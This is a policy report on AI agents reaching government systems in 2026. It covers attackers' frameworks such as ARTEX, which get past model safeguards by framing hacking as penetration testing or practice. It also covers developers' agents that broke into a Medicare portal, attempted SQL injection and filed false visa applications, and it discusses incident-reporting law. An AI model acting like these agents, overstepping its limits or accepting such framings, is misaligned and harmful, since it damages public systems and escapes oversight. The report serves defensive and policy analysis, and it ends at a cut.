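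None of this affects customers, who can still ask Claude to fill in forms. According to Сизов, Anthropic acknowledges that its alignment training, which is meant to make a model behave as its developer intends, is not yet sufficient for skills such as searching the web and operating a computer. An agent needs both to complete a government form. Agencies should expect some false or mistaken submissions from customers' agents too, and a developer that reviews only its own tests won't find them.

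## Attackers' use of AI agents against government networks

Attackers instruct AI agents to break into systems, whereas nobody gave the developers' agents in Australia, Canada or the United States such instructions. In *Defending Against Malicious Use of Agentic Offensive Frameworks* (30 November 2026), CISA says it has "observed and responded to numerous incidents" involving agentic offensive frameworks (AOFs) at federal civilian agencies, state and local governments, and operators of critical infrastructure, such as power and water companies.

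Attackers won't tell a government agency what their AI agent did, so the agency has to detect the attack itself, and it may have only hours to do so.

### What the software automates

CISA names five frameworks: ARTEX, Cairn, PentAGI, HexStrike and Cyber Strike AI. Several began as tools for authorised penetration testing.

A hacker usually starts by finding out which of the target's systems face the internet, then looks for a flaw in one of them, gets in, searches for passwords, uses those to reach something more valuable, and copies the data out. At each stage, someone has to read the results and decide what to try next, which takes time and skill. ARTEX, a penetration testing framework, gives that work to AI agents. According to the FBI's *Threat Overview of ARTEX Autonomous Penetration Testing Framework* (2026), an operator describes a goal in ordinary words, and specialised agents turn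 it into commands and run them with little further help.

ARTEX has no AI model of its own, so the operator connects it to an outside one, such as Claude, GPT or a Chinese model like DeepSeek. The attackers' copies of ARTEX that researchers have analysed mainly use DeepSeek's Flash models. The FBI says this is because the models are cheap and capable, and appear not to refuse when the operator describes the job as penetration testing.

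*FBI flash alert says Artex tool automating cyberattacks at 'machine speed'* (Greig, 2026) identifies the developer as Li Puhua, a Chinese security engineer. The developer withdrew the software on 8 October after reports of abuse, but other people had already copied and adapted it, and a commercial version also exists. In early November researchers could see more than 1,600 ARTEX control panels on the open internet. Some may belong to legitimate testers rather than attackers, but the number shows that withdrawing the software achieved little.

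### Two earlier campaigns with Claude

In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a group it believed was sponsored by the Chinese state had used Claude to attack about thirty organisations, including government agencies, and had broken into a few of them. Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80 to 90% of the work, while people made a handful of important decisions. The hackers had told Claude that it was doing defensive security testing.

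In February 2026, the Israeli company Gambit Security reported that a hacker had used Claude to help steal about 150 gigabytes of data from Mexican government bodies, including the federal tax authority. Some of the bodies Gambit named disputed that they had been breached.

Claude runs on servers that Anthropic controls, so in both cases the company could examine the conversations and close the accounts. A developer can't do this when an attacker runs a downloaded model on a private machine, and requiring developers to report incidents would not help there either.

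### The same techniques, at greater speed

CISA judges that AOFs add speed and scale but no new techniques. Attackers can therefore go after more organisations and try more routes into each one. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) agrees. Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks*, quotes its view that none of the weaknesses is "new or novel".

There may be exceptions. Greig (2026), in *CISA responding to 'numerous' AI attacks on federal, state agencies*, mentions an Amazon report that Chinese hackers allegedly used Cairn to discover a zero-day, a flaw the software's maker doesn't yet know about, while breaking into universities in Asia. One alleged zero-day doesn't overturn a judgement that two national agencies formed from many incidents, but it does mean that installing every available update may not always be enough.

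The FBI says ARTEX is especially good at finding peripheral systems that get less attention, such as supplier portals and old services. Until recently, hackers left many of these alone because few would spend a week on a forgotten portal that might lead nowhere. An agent can check one with little effort, so attackers are now much more likely to find existing flaws in these systems.

The FBI says some ARTEX intrusions went from initial targeting to privileged (administrator-level) access in under three hours. Canadian officials give the same figure for incidents they handled, so the two statements may describe the same cases. *FBI's Countershift cyber campaign focuses on thwarting attackers' use of AI tools* (Otto, 2026) notes that the FBI did not say how common this pace was. Three hours therefore indicates how quickly a fast attack can move, and typical attacks may be slower. It is still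 a sensible figure to plan for, and it is less than a tenth of the time that OpenAI's email to Services Australia went unread.

The evidence on scale also needs care. In one campaign, attackers took personal information on about 67,000 people from South Korean financial institutions. In another, they compromised customers of ConnectWise's cloud backup service, which the FBI says "enabled access" to more than 2,250 further organisations' accounts. But JC Post's *FBI warning* (2026), which reproduces the FBI's text, reports "attempted sign-ins" to the same number. One wording is presumably a correction of the other. Until the FBI clarifies, "attempted sign-ins", which is much less serious than access, is the safer basis for planning.

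### Which government breaches involved AI

CISA has not said how many federal agencies the attacks affected, and a spokesperson declined to give Greig a number. "Numerous" could mean a dozen or several hundred. The alert also doesn't separate successful break-ins from attempts that defenders stopped.

The newest official statement is the FBI's *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks Against US Government* (2026), published on 5 December. It reports that attackers have run AI-enabled campaigns against several sectors, including government and law enforcement, since at least October. Such campaigns probably began earlier, because the FBI's November warning dated ARTEX campaigns, some against governments, to August. Skinner's *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks targeting U.S. government* (2026) notes that the bureau named no targeted agency or culprit and announced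 no arrests.

Many US departments disclosed breaches in the same weeks, but the reporting supports attributing only a few of them to AI.

| Body | What happened | Reported link to AI |
|---|---|---|
| CIA and two other spy agencies | Breach of a shared system for analysing public information | Unnamed people believe the hackers used ARTEX |
| Treasury | Breach | Otto reports a link to ARTEX but gives no evidence |
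| FBI | Hack of a national crime database | None |
| Agriculture | Security incident; some internal applications went offline | None |
| Defense, Transportation, Justice, federal courts | Breaches | None |

The spy agencies' case is the most detailed. *US spy agencies suffer breach of some unclassified information* (2026), a New York Times report published by The Straits Times, says the breach exposed unclassified data belonging to the CIA, the Office of the Director of National Intelligence and the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency. *Unclassified intel system hit by hackers, affecting CIA, ODNI* (Starks, 2026) quotes a source who said no other systems were "currently at risk".

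Two people familiar with the investigation said that early signs, including the use of ARTEX, pointed to China. The use of ARTEX is weak evidence, because anyone could have downloaded the tool. A Chinese engineer wrote it, and Microsoft says Chinese state-backed groups now use it, but Microsoft has also seen a group based in Cambodia use it against banks.

The widespread technology outages in November were not necessarily attacks. Skinner reports that officials blamed most of them on technical problems, and The Straits Times reports the same about a days-long failure of the NSA's internal classified network.

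Even investigators with full access to a victim's logs may struggle to establish that an attacker used an AI agent. The FBI suggests looking for bursts of traffic, accounts that appear within seconds, and the word "artex" in file names or in the label that visiting software sends. The label and the traffic are no stronger evidence here than with developers' agents. CISA's count may therefore miss a careful attacker who uses an AI agent framework and include a noisy one who uses an old script.

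### Alerts from Switzerland, Italy and Germany

European agencies issued similar warnings in late November. Otto (2026), in *AI hacking frameworks are speeding up cyberattacks*, reports that Switzerland's cyber agency had for the first time confirmed attacks in which an AI agent helped carry out the intrusion. The attacks affected organisations and critical infrastructure operators in at least two sectors.

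Italy's agency described one such system, in which a coordinating agent assigned tasks and reviewed results while five others gathered information, mapped targets, found flaws, broke in and kept the access open. The software included instructions for the AI model to treat hacking tasks as practice exercises, which got around the model's safety rules. After breaching one machine, the agents used it to reach others not directly connected to the internet. The agency said the agents compromised large numbers of systems within hours and sometimes wrote new malicious code on the spot to evade security tools.

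Claudia Plattner, who heads Germany's Federal Office for Information Security, said the country might have to prepare for "an avalanche of new cyberattacks" if autonomous attacks become available at low prices.

How soon that happens depends partly on how much skill the attacks still require. The FBI says ARTEX lets people with minimal expertise run complex operations. Ian Gray of the security company Flashpoint told Otto that criminals were still learning to run the free frameworks, and that some were asking for tutors on Russian-language forums. Both can be true, since a tool can require far less skill than hacking by hand and still be too hard for a beginner. Gray is watching for services that run the framework for a fee, which would remove most of the remaining difficulty.

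On 30 November, the Canadian government said it had discovered AI agent activity and might take some public web pages and services offline while it installed security updates.

### What CISA asks agencies to do

Most of the advice in CISA's alert on cyberattacks that use AI agents would also have been good ten years ago. *CISA shares advice for repelling agentic AI–fueled cyberattacks* (Geller, 2026) summarises the agency's position as the same protections with greater urgency. Each protection matters for a slightly different reason when attackers move faster.

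Agencies can reduce their exposure by taking systems off the public internet, or by adding protection to those that have to stay on it. This helps most against an attacker who tests every system it can reach. A human hacker might never try an old portal, but an AI agent will, so each system an agency removes is one that would otherwise have been tested. The agency first needs a list of its systems. The FBI recommends including supplier portals, the servers behind mobile apps, and anything that individual business units built for themselves.

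CISA also wants agencies to install security updates promptly, starting with the riskiest flaws. It refers them to Binding Operational Directive 26-04, which provides a framework for ranking updates by risk. Large agencies need such a ranking because they can't install every update at once. Federal civilian agencies must follow CISA's binding operational directives, while states, cities and companies may treat them as advice.

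The FBI says AI-enabled attacks rapidly chain together several minor weaknesses to gain administrative control. An agency that ranks flaws one at a time by severity could leave such a chain in place because no single flaw looks serious. The FBI therefore recommends first fixing weaknesses that lie on a path to critical systems. If an agency can't update a system quickly, CISA suggests that it consider taking the system offline, as Canada has said it may do.

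Stronger login means multifactor authentication that resists phishing, such as a physical security key that works only with the genuine website. An agent that finds or guesses a password can't log in with it alone. This protects people's accounts better than machines' accounts, because programs also log in to one another, often with a permanent access key stored in a file. Agents look for these access keys and use them within moments. The FBI's answer is to issue access keys that expire quickly and allow only one narrow task.

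CISA adds two measures that limit what an intruder can do once inside. Least privilege gives each account only the access it needs, and segmentation divides a network so that compromising one machine doesn't give access to the rest. Both would have hindered the agents in Italy, which depended on moving from machine to machine. They also work when nobody is monitoring the network, which helps if an attack comes at night.

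An intruder with administrator access can delete a machine's logs, and a fast one may do so before anyone looks at them. CISA tells agencies to send logs immediately to a separate system that defenders monitor and protect from tampering. This lets investigators work out what the attacker took, though it doesn't stop the attack.

Central logs also make automatic alarms possible. CISA recommends watching for high-volume bursts of activity, disabled security tools, and unusual outgoing traffic. The FBI describes ARTEX as noisy, so an alarm for bursts of activity has a good chance of detecting it. Such an alarm might also have drawn attention to the developers' agents at the US Department of Education.

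Detecting an attack isn't enough if the attacker finishes before the agency responds. CISA asks agencies to rehearse their response and decide in advance who may carry out pre-approved, tested containment steps. In its December announcement, the FBI goes further and recommends that systems automatically revoke stolen credentials and isolate affected machines, with staff reviewing the decision afterwards.

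Automatic containment is probably right for an internal file server, where a false alarm wastes an hour of work. It is harder to justify for a system that pays benefits or dispatches ambulances, because containment could cause an outage. An agency has to decide this for each system before an attack, and a rehearsal is a good way to find out which services can withstand a sudden disconnection.

### The FBI's Countershift campaign

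The FBI launched Countershift, a 90-day campaign, on the same day as CISA's alert. Officials described it as a "whole-of-government effort" (Caputo, 2026, *New FBI program targets AI cyberattacks*). It runs until 1 March 2027 and involves all 55 FBI field offices, along with experts from CISA and the NSA (Sanders, 2026, *FBI launches new plan to protect Americans from cyberattacks*).

*As Threats Evolve, FBI Helps Operators Keep Pace* (gHale, 2026) lists the campaign's six responses, each paired with a change in how attacks happen. Several of the responses overlap with CISA's alert. The others include checking software updates from trusted suppliers before installing them, confirming the identity of remote job applicants, making sure that an attack can't also disable the systems needed for recovery, and limiting what an organisation's own AI tools can do.

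The most useful part of Countershift may be its attempt to get victims to call the FBI sooner. Many do so only after an attack is over. When attackers target many organisations at once, an early call from one victim can help warn the others. Harry Thomas, co-founder of the security company Frenos, told Zurier that if the FBI sees the same thing at three companies, he wants "the fourth to hear about it while there's still time to act".

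Thomas also thinks the government is late, and the dates partly support him. The FBI traces ARTEX campaigns back to August but published its first detailed warning on 13 November, five weeks after the developer withdrew the software over abuse. It is unclear how much the bureau knew in August.

### Who is there to do the work

Most agencies that haven't followed this advice already know about it, but they lack staff or money or depend on systems too old to update.

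CISA was responding to "numerous" incidents after losing almost a third of its staff. It shrank from about 3,400 employees at the start of 2025 to about 2,400 by the end of that year, before the ARTEX attacks began. Its leadership is also stretched. The Straits Times reports that Jay Clayton is both the director of national intelligence and President Trump's acting cyber director.

State and local governments have also lost free warnings and security services from the Multi-State Information Sharing and Analysis Center. CISA funded the centre until September 2025, and it then moved to paid membership. A large state can afford the fee more easily than a small town with two IT staff, but attackers who automate their work have little reason to skip small towns.

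Louis Eichenbaum of the security company ColorTokens told Zurier that a rural hospital or water utility may have nobody watching alerts overnight. He and Thomas want the federal government to fund round-the-clock monitoring that small operators can share. Security companies would benefit from such spending, but the timing of attacks supports their argument, since a fast intrusion takes three hours and an office that closes at six in the evening and opens at eight in the morning is unwatched for fourteen.

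Hiring outside help after a breach may also have become harder, because incident response firms are busy. Greig reports that these firms told Reuters they had seen 30% to 100% more breaches over the past month than a year earlier. AI may not explain the whole increase.

Audits from before the current attacks found weaknesses in the areas CISA now stresses. In December 2023 the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported that 20 of 23 agencies had missed the deadline for meeting the government's full logging requirements. In 2025 it examined the 11 federal legacy systems most in need of modernisation and found that seven had known security vulnerabilities. Agencies may have improved their logs since 2023. Old systems change more slowly, and some can't be updated at all, so isolating them would help more than telling their owners to patch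 faster.

Britain's National Audit Office reported in January 2025 that independent reviews of 58 critical government IT systems had found significant gaps, including in monitoring and response planning. Departments were running at least 228 legacy systems. In *Cyber chief*, the NCSC blames "tech on the cheap" for leaving British organisations exposed and calls for urgent investment.

Buying new equipment would solve only part of the problem. The same British audit found that one in three cybersecurity jobs in government was vacant or filled by temporary staff. Automatic containment can act when no one is on duty, but people still have to decide which systems it may shut off, test it, and restore service after a false alarm.

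## Who must tell a government, and how soon

On 9 October 2026, the day Anthropic disclosed Claude's unintended actions, the White House told AI companies that they had to report such incidents. The leaders of the Super Intelligence Force (SI Force), President Trump's task force on advanced AI, wrote that "this notification and remediation process is not optional" in a statement that Curi and colleagues published in full. But no reporting law clearly covered the case that prompted the statement, in which Claude sent visa applications to the State Department.

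### What the SI Force demanded

The leaders said companies "must immediately disclose incidents involving their models", repair any harm, cooperate with federal and state law enforcement, and work with the owners of affected systems to prevent a repeat. They told Anthropic to be fully open with the affected organisations and the public and to provide "remediation services" to anyone harmed.

The leaders did not define an incident, say how soon "immediately" is, or name an office to contact. Anthropic had found its incidents in late September, one to two weeks before it reported them. The leaders warned that they would not tolerate "delayed notification", but they didn't say whether this delay was too long. Curi and colleagues note that the leaders also named no penalty for a company that fails to report and no way to enforce the demand.

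The leaders cited as their authority the government's responsibility to protect its own systems and a "memorandum of understanding" with the leading developers. The memorandum is presumably the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a two-page document that Trump and executives of six companies signed on 29 September. According to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026), the companies agreed to set up internal controls on their models, an internal team to check those controls, an outside auditor, and an independent board committee to oversee the rest. The controls are meant to stop models from hacking or otherwise getting into systems in unintended ways.

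Under this arrangement, people who find a problem report it to the board committee, which makes sure the company fixes it. None of the four commitments involves telling a government, or the owner of a system a model has broken into. The accord therefore gives some support to the demand for remediation but very little to the demand for notification.

The accord is also voluntary and creates no new regulatory requirements. Trump called it morally binding and said AI firms should police themselves. Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and xAI signed it. The SI Force addressed its demand to all AI companies, which would include MiniMax and Z.ai, the Chinese developers whose models tried to get past bot checks at the US Environmental Protection Agency. Neither of those two has signed the accord, so it is hard to argue that they are even morally bound by it.

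A White House task force can't normally create a legal duty by issuing a statement, because such a duty requires an act of Congress or a regulation that an agency makes under one. "Not optional" is better understood as a warning from officials who can put pressure on companies in other ways. One of the four leaders, Andrew Ferguson, chairs the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which can take companies to court over unfair or deceptive practices. *Trump AI directive sparks questions* (Gold, 2026) calls the demand "a rare effort" by the administration to exert more power over AI firms.

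### What has happened since

The SI Force held its first official meeting on 15 October and adopted its charter. *White House's AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026) reports that this started a 120-day period for deciding how the government should handle AI, which would end on 12 February 2027. The task force also commissioned a report on AI risk from the president's science advisers, with "model control and accountability" as one of its three subjects.

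The most relevant decision was to put Emil Michael, an under secretary at the Pentagon, in charge of building a system for developers to warn the government of breaches, hacks and jailbreaks. A jailbreak is a trick that gets a model to ignore its safety rules. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that the meeting did not discuss any new laws or rules.

By mid-November the task force may have softened its approach. Emergent's *White House Eases AI Liability to Boost Incident Reporting*, which relies on an unnamed official, reports that the task force urged federal agencies to limit companies' liability for the next 12 months if they report critical incidents. Officials reportedly worried that the threat of regulatory action was discouraging companies from sharing information.

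On 3 December the six signatories agreed on dates for carrying out the accord. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* reports that each company will form an internal safety team and hire an external auditor by 31 December, and have minimum standards for its internal controls by 31 January 2027. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) lists no deadline for reporting an incident, such as telling an agency that a model had broken into its website, although the SI Force had demanded immediate disclosure almost two months earlier.

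### The duties in law

Several laws do set deadlines. Some apply to the organisation that suffers an incident and others to the developer of the model.

| Law | Who reports | To whom | What counts | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US federal agency rules | Civilian federal agencies | CISA | Possible compromise of an agency's system | One hour after security staff identify it |
| US critical-infrastructure law (CIRCIA) | Operators such as power and water companies | CISA | A substantial cyber incident at the operator | 72 hours after the operator reasonably believes it happened |
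| California's SB 53 | Developers of frontier models | California's Office of Emergency Services | Deaths, injuries or catastrophic harm, and some dangerous deception by a model | 15 days after discovery; 24 hours if life is in imminent danger |
| New York's RAISE Act | Developers with over $500 million in annual revenue | An office in the state's Department of Financial Services | Much the same as in California | 72 hours |
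| EU AI Act | Developers of the most capable general-purpose models | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | Serious incidents, such as a death or major disruption of critical infrastructure | "Without undue delay" |

The Federal Information Security Modernization Act (FISMA) requires federal agencies to report incidents, and CISA's notification guidelines set the one-hour limit. FISMA's definition of an incident includes a violation of law or of a system's acceptable use policy, but the one-hour limit applies only when an agency's systems or data may have been compromised. An agency must also tell Congress about a major incident within seven days.

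The Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act (CIRCIA) became law in 2022, but its reporting duty does not apply until CISA's final rule takes effect. In late September 2026, Infosecurity Magazine still described operators as bracing for the new rules. The rule CISA proposed in 2024 would also cover local governments that serve 50,000 people or more.

SB 53, in force since January 2026, mainly concerns catastrophic risk, which it defines as the risk of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion of damage. Developers must also report a model that deceives them to get around their controls, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

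The RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Illinois's SB 315, a similar law for large frontier developers, takes effect at the same time. SB 315 is the first state law to require annual independent audits of these developers, starting in 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster. An auditor who reads a sample of a company's records might find incidents that the company missed or chose not to report, which a reporting deadline alone can't reveal.

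In Europe, a code of practice that OpenAI and Anthropic have signed defines "without undue delay" more exactly. A developer has two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and fifteen for other serious harm. The period starts when the developer becomes aware that its model was involved.

### Which of the 2026 cases would have triggered a report

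The breach of Australia's Medicare statistics portal is the most serious of the government cases. The American state laws would not have covered it even if they had applied to every developer and every victim, because nobody was hurt and the damage was far below $1 billion. *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a September 2026 policy brief from the AI governance think tank GovAI, reports that California officials said the break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's models also did not meet the threshold for mandatory reporting.

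The European rules come closest to requiring a company to tell an affected government. OpenAI notified EU authorities about the Hugging Face incident, and the code's category of serious cybersecurity breaches might include an agent that runs commands on a government's server. If so, OpenAI would have had to report the Medicare breach by 17 August, five days after documenting it. Services Australia heard about the breach on 10 September. But OpenAI's report would have gone to the EU, and an EU official would then have had to decide to tell the Australian government.

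The act also might not cover this model, because its duties generally apply to models that a company places on the European market, and OpenAI never meant to release this one. GovAI recommends that reporting laws explicitly cover incidents during training, evaluation and internal use. Every developer's incident in this account that reached a government website seems to fall into one of those groups.

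If the portal had belonged to a US federal agency, the agency would have had to report even a possible compromise to CISA, so its staff could not have first spent four days checking whether the flaw was real. On Services Australia's timeline, they would have read OpenAI's email at 2.12pm on a Friday and had to report within an hour, by 3.12pm. That would have been a considerable improvement on what happened in September, but it would not have changed what happened in June, July or August.

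The attempted SQL injection at the Department of Education is less clearly reportable. A failed attempt doesn't compromise a database, so the department could reasonably conclude that the one-hour rule did not apply. The attempt also falls far below the thresholds in the state and European laws. Only a rule on near misses would reliably cover it, and GovAI wants mandatory reporting extended to near misses.

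The visa applications would probably not have triggered a report either. The State Department's form worked properly and nobody got into its systems. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) argues that the case looks much like an "SI control incident", a term from voluntary federal guidance, because the model left its practice environment for a live government process. A lawyer might argue that a false visa application breaks the law and so meets FISMA's broad definition of an incident, but the duty to report would then fall on the State Department, which knew nothing until Anthropic called.

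### Nobody has to tell the agency

None of these laws requires a developer to notify the agency whose system its model entered. A developer reports to an emergency office in California, a financial regulator in New York, or the AI Office in Brussels. California's office is allowed but not required to pass a report on to other state agencies or the federal government. Under the two federal laws, the victim files the report.

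The gap exists partly because lawmakers had other situations in mind. Data breach laws commonly require a company that stores someone else's data to tell the owner when it loses the data, but a developer whose agent breaks into an agency's systems from outside wasn't storing anything for the agency. The AI laws were written with catastrophes in mind, which victims usually notice without being told. An agency may not notice an agent that reads a server's settings and leaves. A contract between an agency and a developer can require direct notice, but the agency may have no contract with the company whose agent reaches its systems.

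The voluntary guidance from NIST, NSA and CISA does better because it lists coordinating with affected parties and notifying the government as separate practices. A developer that follows it would do both.

Strict deadlines for agencies are less effective than they appear unless someone has a duty to notify the agency. The one-hour limit starts when an agency's security staff identify a possible compromise. At the State Department, the first false application had been in the system for more than four months before anyone there had reason to look at it. The department could have met every deadline in federal law throughout that time. An unread notice in a public inbox doesn't start the hour either, so an agency gets more time if it checks its email less often.

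### OpenAI's request to Congress

In September 2026 OpenAI asked Congress to require prompt written notice when a model gets around security controls, The Next Web reports. It emailed Services Australia the same week, 29 days after documenting the Medicare breach. By then it still had not told two of the other Australian bodies.

A company can have a good reason to ask for a rule it has not been following. A developer that reports its own incidents gets bad headlines that a competitor can avoid by staying quiet, and a law would require both to report. OpenAI may also prefer one federal rule to a growing number of state laws.

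The proposed trigger is much better than California's because it depends on what the model did rather than on how many people were hurt. The Medicare breach would clearly qualify. The injection attempt at the Department of Education might not, since the model tried to get around a control and failed. A false tip sent through an open police form would probably fall outside the rule.

Thallam (*With Mythos, a Fable as Old as Time*, 2026) also thinks Congress could set up a reporting regime, though for a less dramatic reason. He or she argues that the recent failures came from faulty test environments and that years-old cybersecurity standards could have prevented them. If that is right, even reports of routine errors would be useful, because the same misconfigured connection could turn up at several companies.

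The best argument for compulsory notice is how companies acted without it. OpenAI took 37 days to tell the New South Wales crime statistics bureau what its August review had found, and 43 days to tell the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare (AIHW). Anthropic took between one and two weeks to tell the Philadelphia police about a false murder tip, but in July it had taken no more than three days to notify the companies its models broke into. So companies can give notice quickly, and the slow notices reflect a choice to finish other work first. Under a 72-hour limit, Services Australia would have heard by 15 August, and its staff could have closed the flaw about a month sooner.

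### Too many reports

Agents visit government websites constantly. On one day in June, they sent the Department of Education's site more than 200,000 requests, of which one contained the injection. If a law required notice of every odd request, officials would receive hundreds of notices about harmless traffic and soon stop reading them closely, so they could miss the few that matter.

This is a good argument against a badly drafted duty, but it doesn't justify letting companies set the threshold, because OpenAI used its own unpublished thresholds to decide that activity at the AIHW did not need disclosure. A law can require an individual notice when a model breaks into a system, tries to, or submits false information, and let developers report heavy but ordinary traffic in a monthly summary to the national cyber agency.

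Including near misses would increase the volume of reports, but they often contain the useful patterns. Hoefer points out that near misses can reveal what nearly fails repeatedly, whereas an accident reveals what failed once. An individual agency can do little with such patterns, but a national body that sees the same trick fail at several agencies can warn the others.

### Unfixed flaws and honest reports

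A notice may describe a flaw that has not yet been fixed. If the notice leaks, or if an intruder reads the government's collection of notices, attackers learn which flaws they can still exploit. The autumn's breaches at US departments and spy agencies make this risk plausible.

However, a flaw remains until the system's owner learns of it and fixes it. The Medicare portal stayed open for 29 days while OpenAI knew about the breach and Services Australia did not. The sensible course is to tell the owner everything immediately, send the national agency the same report without the working commands, and tell the public after the repair. The SI Force asked Anthropic for "immediate and full transparency" to both the affected organisations and the public. That demand needs some refinement, because an immediate public account of the Medicare flaw would have helped anyone who wanted to copy the agent.

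The hardest objection to answer is that reporting duties may discourage companies from looking for incidents. The duties start when a company knows about an incident, so a company that searches its records less will have fewer incidents to report and fewer deadlines to miss. A strict notice law with heavy penalties could therefore leave governments knowing less than they do now.

Hoefer adds that a candid report sets out what failed, what engineers knew and when, all of which could be useful to a plaintiff, a regulator or a prosecutor. A company's lawyers will notice that the leaders of the SI Force, which would receive the report, include the chair of the FTC.

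Governments can deal with this in two ways. One is to make honest reporting safer. GovAI suggests trying out safe harbours, which protect a company from some penalties if it reports early and candidly. The 12-month limit on liability that Emergent describes would be a version of this, but federal guidance to federal agencies can't stop a state attorney general or a private plaintiff from suing. A safe harbour should cover only the report and what the company discloses in it on time. If it excused the incident itself, a careless developer could avoid responsibility just by reporting it.

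The other is to make it harder for developers to remain unaware of incidents. A law could require them to keep records of what their agents do on outside systems and to search those records regularly, with an auditor checking that they do. GovAI recommends that governments specify which data developers must preserve. The auditors that the six companies are about to hire could do this checking, but the companies have not agreed to a deadline for the audits or to have the auditors look for unreported incidents.

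A notice law for large developers will miss some agents. Matias and Zhang (2026), in *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*, argue that freely downloadable models urgently need independent incident reporting too. They cite researchers at the University of Toronto, who showed in June that such models, running on local machines, could power a computer worm that changes its strategy as it spreads. No developer watches those machines or holds the transcripts, so victims and outside researchers need somewhere to send reports. The more reliable attribution methods that GovAI calls for would help them find out who was running an agent.

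### What a workable notice looks like

The AI company should notify the security team of the agency whose system the model reached, by telephone and in writing, and send a copy to the national cyber agency at the same time. The copy matters when the affected agency is small, because a city police department, for example, may not know how to interpret a call from an AI company. It also helps the national agency notice when several agencies have received similar calls.

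OpenAI's email to Services Australia described a break-in as a "security vulnerability", and staff handled it accordingly. A better notice would open by saying that an AI model run by this company entered, tried to enter, or sent false information to a named system. It would then give:

- the exact page or form, and the times in Coordinated Universal Time, which would have avoided the confusion over whether the Medicare breach happened on 18 or 19 June
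- the network addresses the agency should look for in its logs, including those of any relay service the agent used
- the commands or text the agent sent, and what it read, changed or left behind
- whether the agent saw any passwords or keys, with "not yet known" as an acceptable answer
- whether the activity has stopped, and how the company knows
- other organisations that the same model may have affected
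- the name and telephone number of an engineer who can answer questions that day

The question about passwords needs particular care, because OpenAI's first answer to Services Australia was wrong. Until the developer has checked properly, the agency should assume its passwords were exposed and change them, which usually takes little effort.

Both sides also need to preserve evidence. The developer should keep the full transcript, a record of every request its tools sent, and the exact version of the model and its instructions. It should also ask the agency to stop any scheduled deletion of the relevant logs, so that the agency can compare the developer's account with its own records. GovAI would require an independent investigation of a serious case, which seems right when the company responsible holds the only complete record.

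Twenty-four hours is a reasonable deadline for reporting a successful break-in, because the first notice needs little more than the name of the system and the fact that a model got in. Three days would be enough for a failed attack or a false form. The deadline should run from when anyone at the company recognises that the model acted on an outside system. If it ran from the end of the company's investigation, a company that investigated thoroughly could take a month and still report on time. Early notices will contain mistakes, so the law should let companies correct them without penalty. On this schedule, Services Australia would have heard on 13 August, and the AIHW by 15 August instead of 24 September.

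A developer can warn a government quickly only if somebody answers. An agency with a round-the-clock security centre should publish the centre's telephone number and have it receive developers' notices directly. Smaller bodies can publish the national cyber agency's number instead. The person on duty needs short written instructions to treat the notice as a report of an intrusion, ask the developer for its evidence at once, and tell the officials who coordinate a national response on the same day.

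Michael's reporting system could become the American contact point if it forwards each notice to the affected agency within hours. It would also need to handle foreign victims. Most of the leading developers are American, but the first government website that one of their agents is known to have broken into was Australian. A report sent only to the US government would not have alerted the Australian government.

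## The US guidance on responding to agent incidents

On 16 October 2026, NIST, NSA and CISA published *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response*, a set of ten voluntary practices for handling accidents like the Medicare breach. The guidance covers incidents in which an agent oversteps its limits without anyone telling it to. CISA covered attackers' agents separately in its November alert.

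US work on this guidance began before the summer's incidents. Raunak and Cihon (2026), two NIST staff members, quote the White House's AI Action Plan, which told NIST to help incident response teams prepare for AI failures with standards, best practices and equipment. According to NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), more than 400 people attended a 14 May meeting on the subject, five weeks before OpenAI's agent entered the Medicare portal.

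### Who the guidance is for

The guidance is mainly for organisations that train or test highly capable agents on long tasks with little human supervision. It focuses particularly on unreleased models and models with reduced safeguards (Hale, 2026, *Incident Response Practices for SI Agents*). The agent in the Medicare case fits this description. The practices may also apply to organisations that run such agents in their own work.

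The guidance treats organisations reached by somebody else's agent, such as Services Australia and the Philadelphia police, as "affected parties" whom the developer should contact, but it does not address them directly. A government department could be in any of these positions, since it might test a model, use an agent to process applications, and own a website that an outside agent visits.

### What counts as an incident

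An "SI control incident" occurs when an agent takes "significant uninstructed actions" that compromise the limits its operator set, whether stated or implied. The definition depends on the developer's rules and does not require harm to an outsider. For example, an agent looking up school statistics breaks an implicit rule by trying to hack a website, so the attempt can qualify even if it fails.

The three agencies also give examples that involve no hacking, such as unauthorised payments or contact with outsiders. Another example is an agent that exploits a misconfigured setting. That would cover Anthropic's July cases, in which a setup error had left internet access open.

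In its announcement, the NSA (2026) described control incidents more loosely than the guidance does, as significant actions "with real-world impacts" outside the user's intent. A developer relying on that summary might leave out a failed attack, so it should use the guidance's definition.

The word "significant" is a weakness in the definition because the agencies ask each organisation to set its own criteria for now, and list severity scores as an area for future work. A developer could therefore follow the guidance and still use thresholds like those that delayed OpenAI's notice to the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare.

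### Preparing for an incident

Practice 1 covers technical controls. A developer should give an agent only the access its task requires and state the task's limits in its instructions. Where possible, the agent should be able to reach only approved websites, through a gateway the developer monitors. Agents should communicate with one another only through intended channels, which would rule out improvised message boards like the one OpenAI's agents used before the Hugging Face attack. The developer should expect agents to "locate and exploit misconfigurations and vulnerabilities" frequently, and needs a way to stop an agent quickly.

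Under Practice 2, which covers people and procedures, developers should decide in advance what counts as an incident, run drills, work with outside auditors, and set up a channel for outsiders to report incidents. An agency that finds strange requests in its logs could use that channel to ask whether they came from the developer's model. The agency would still have to guess which developer to ask, so it might work better for a national cyber agency to ask all of them at once.

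### Detecting one

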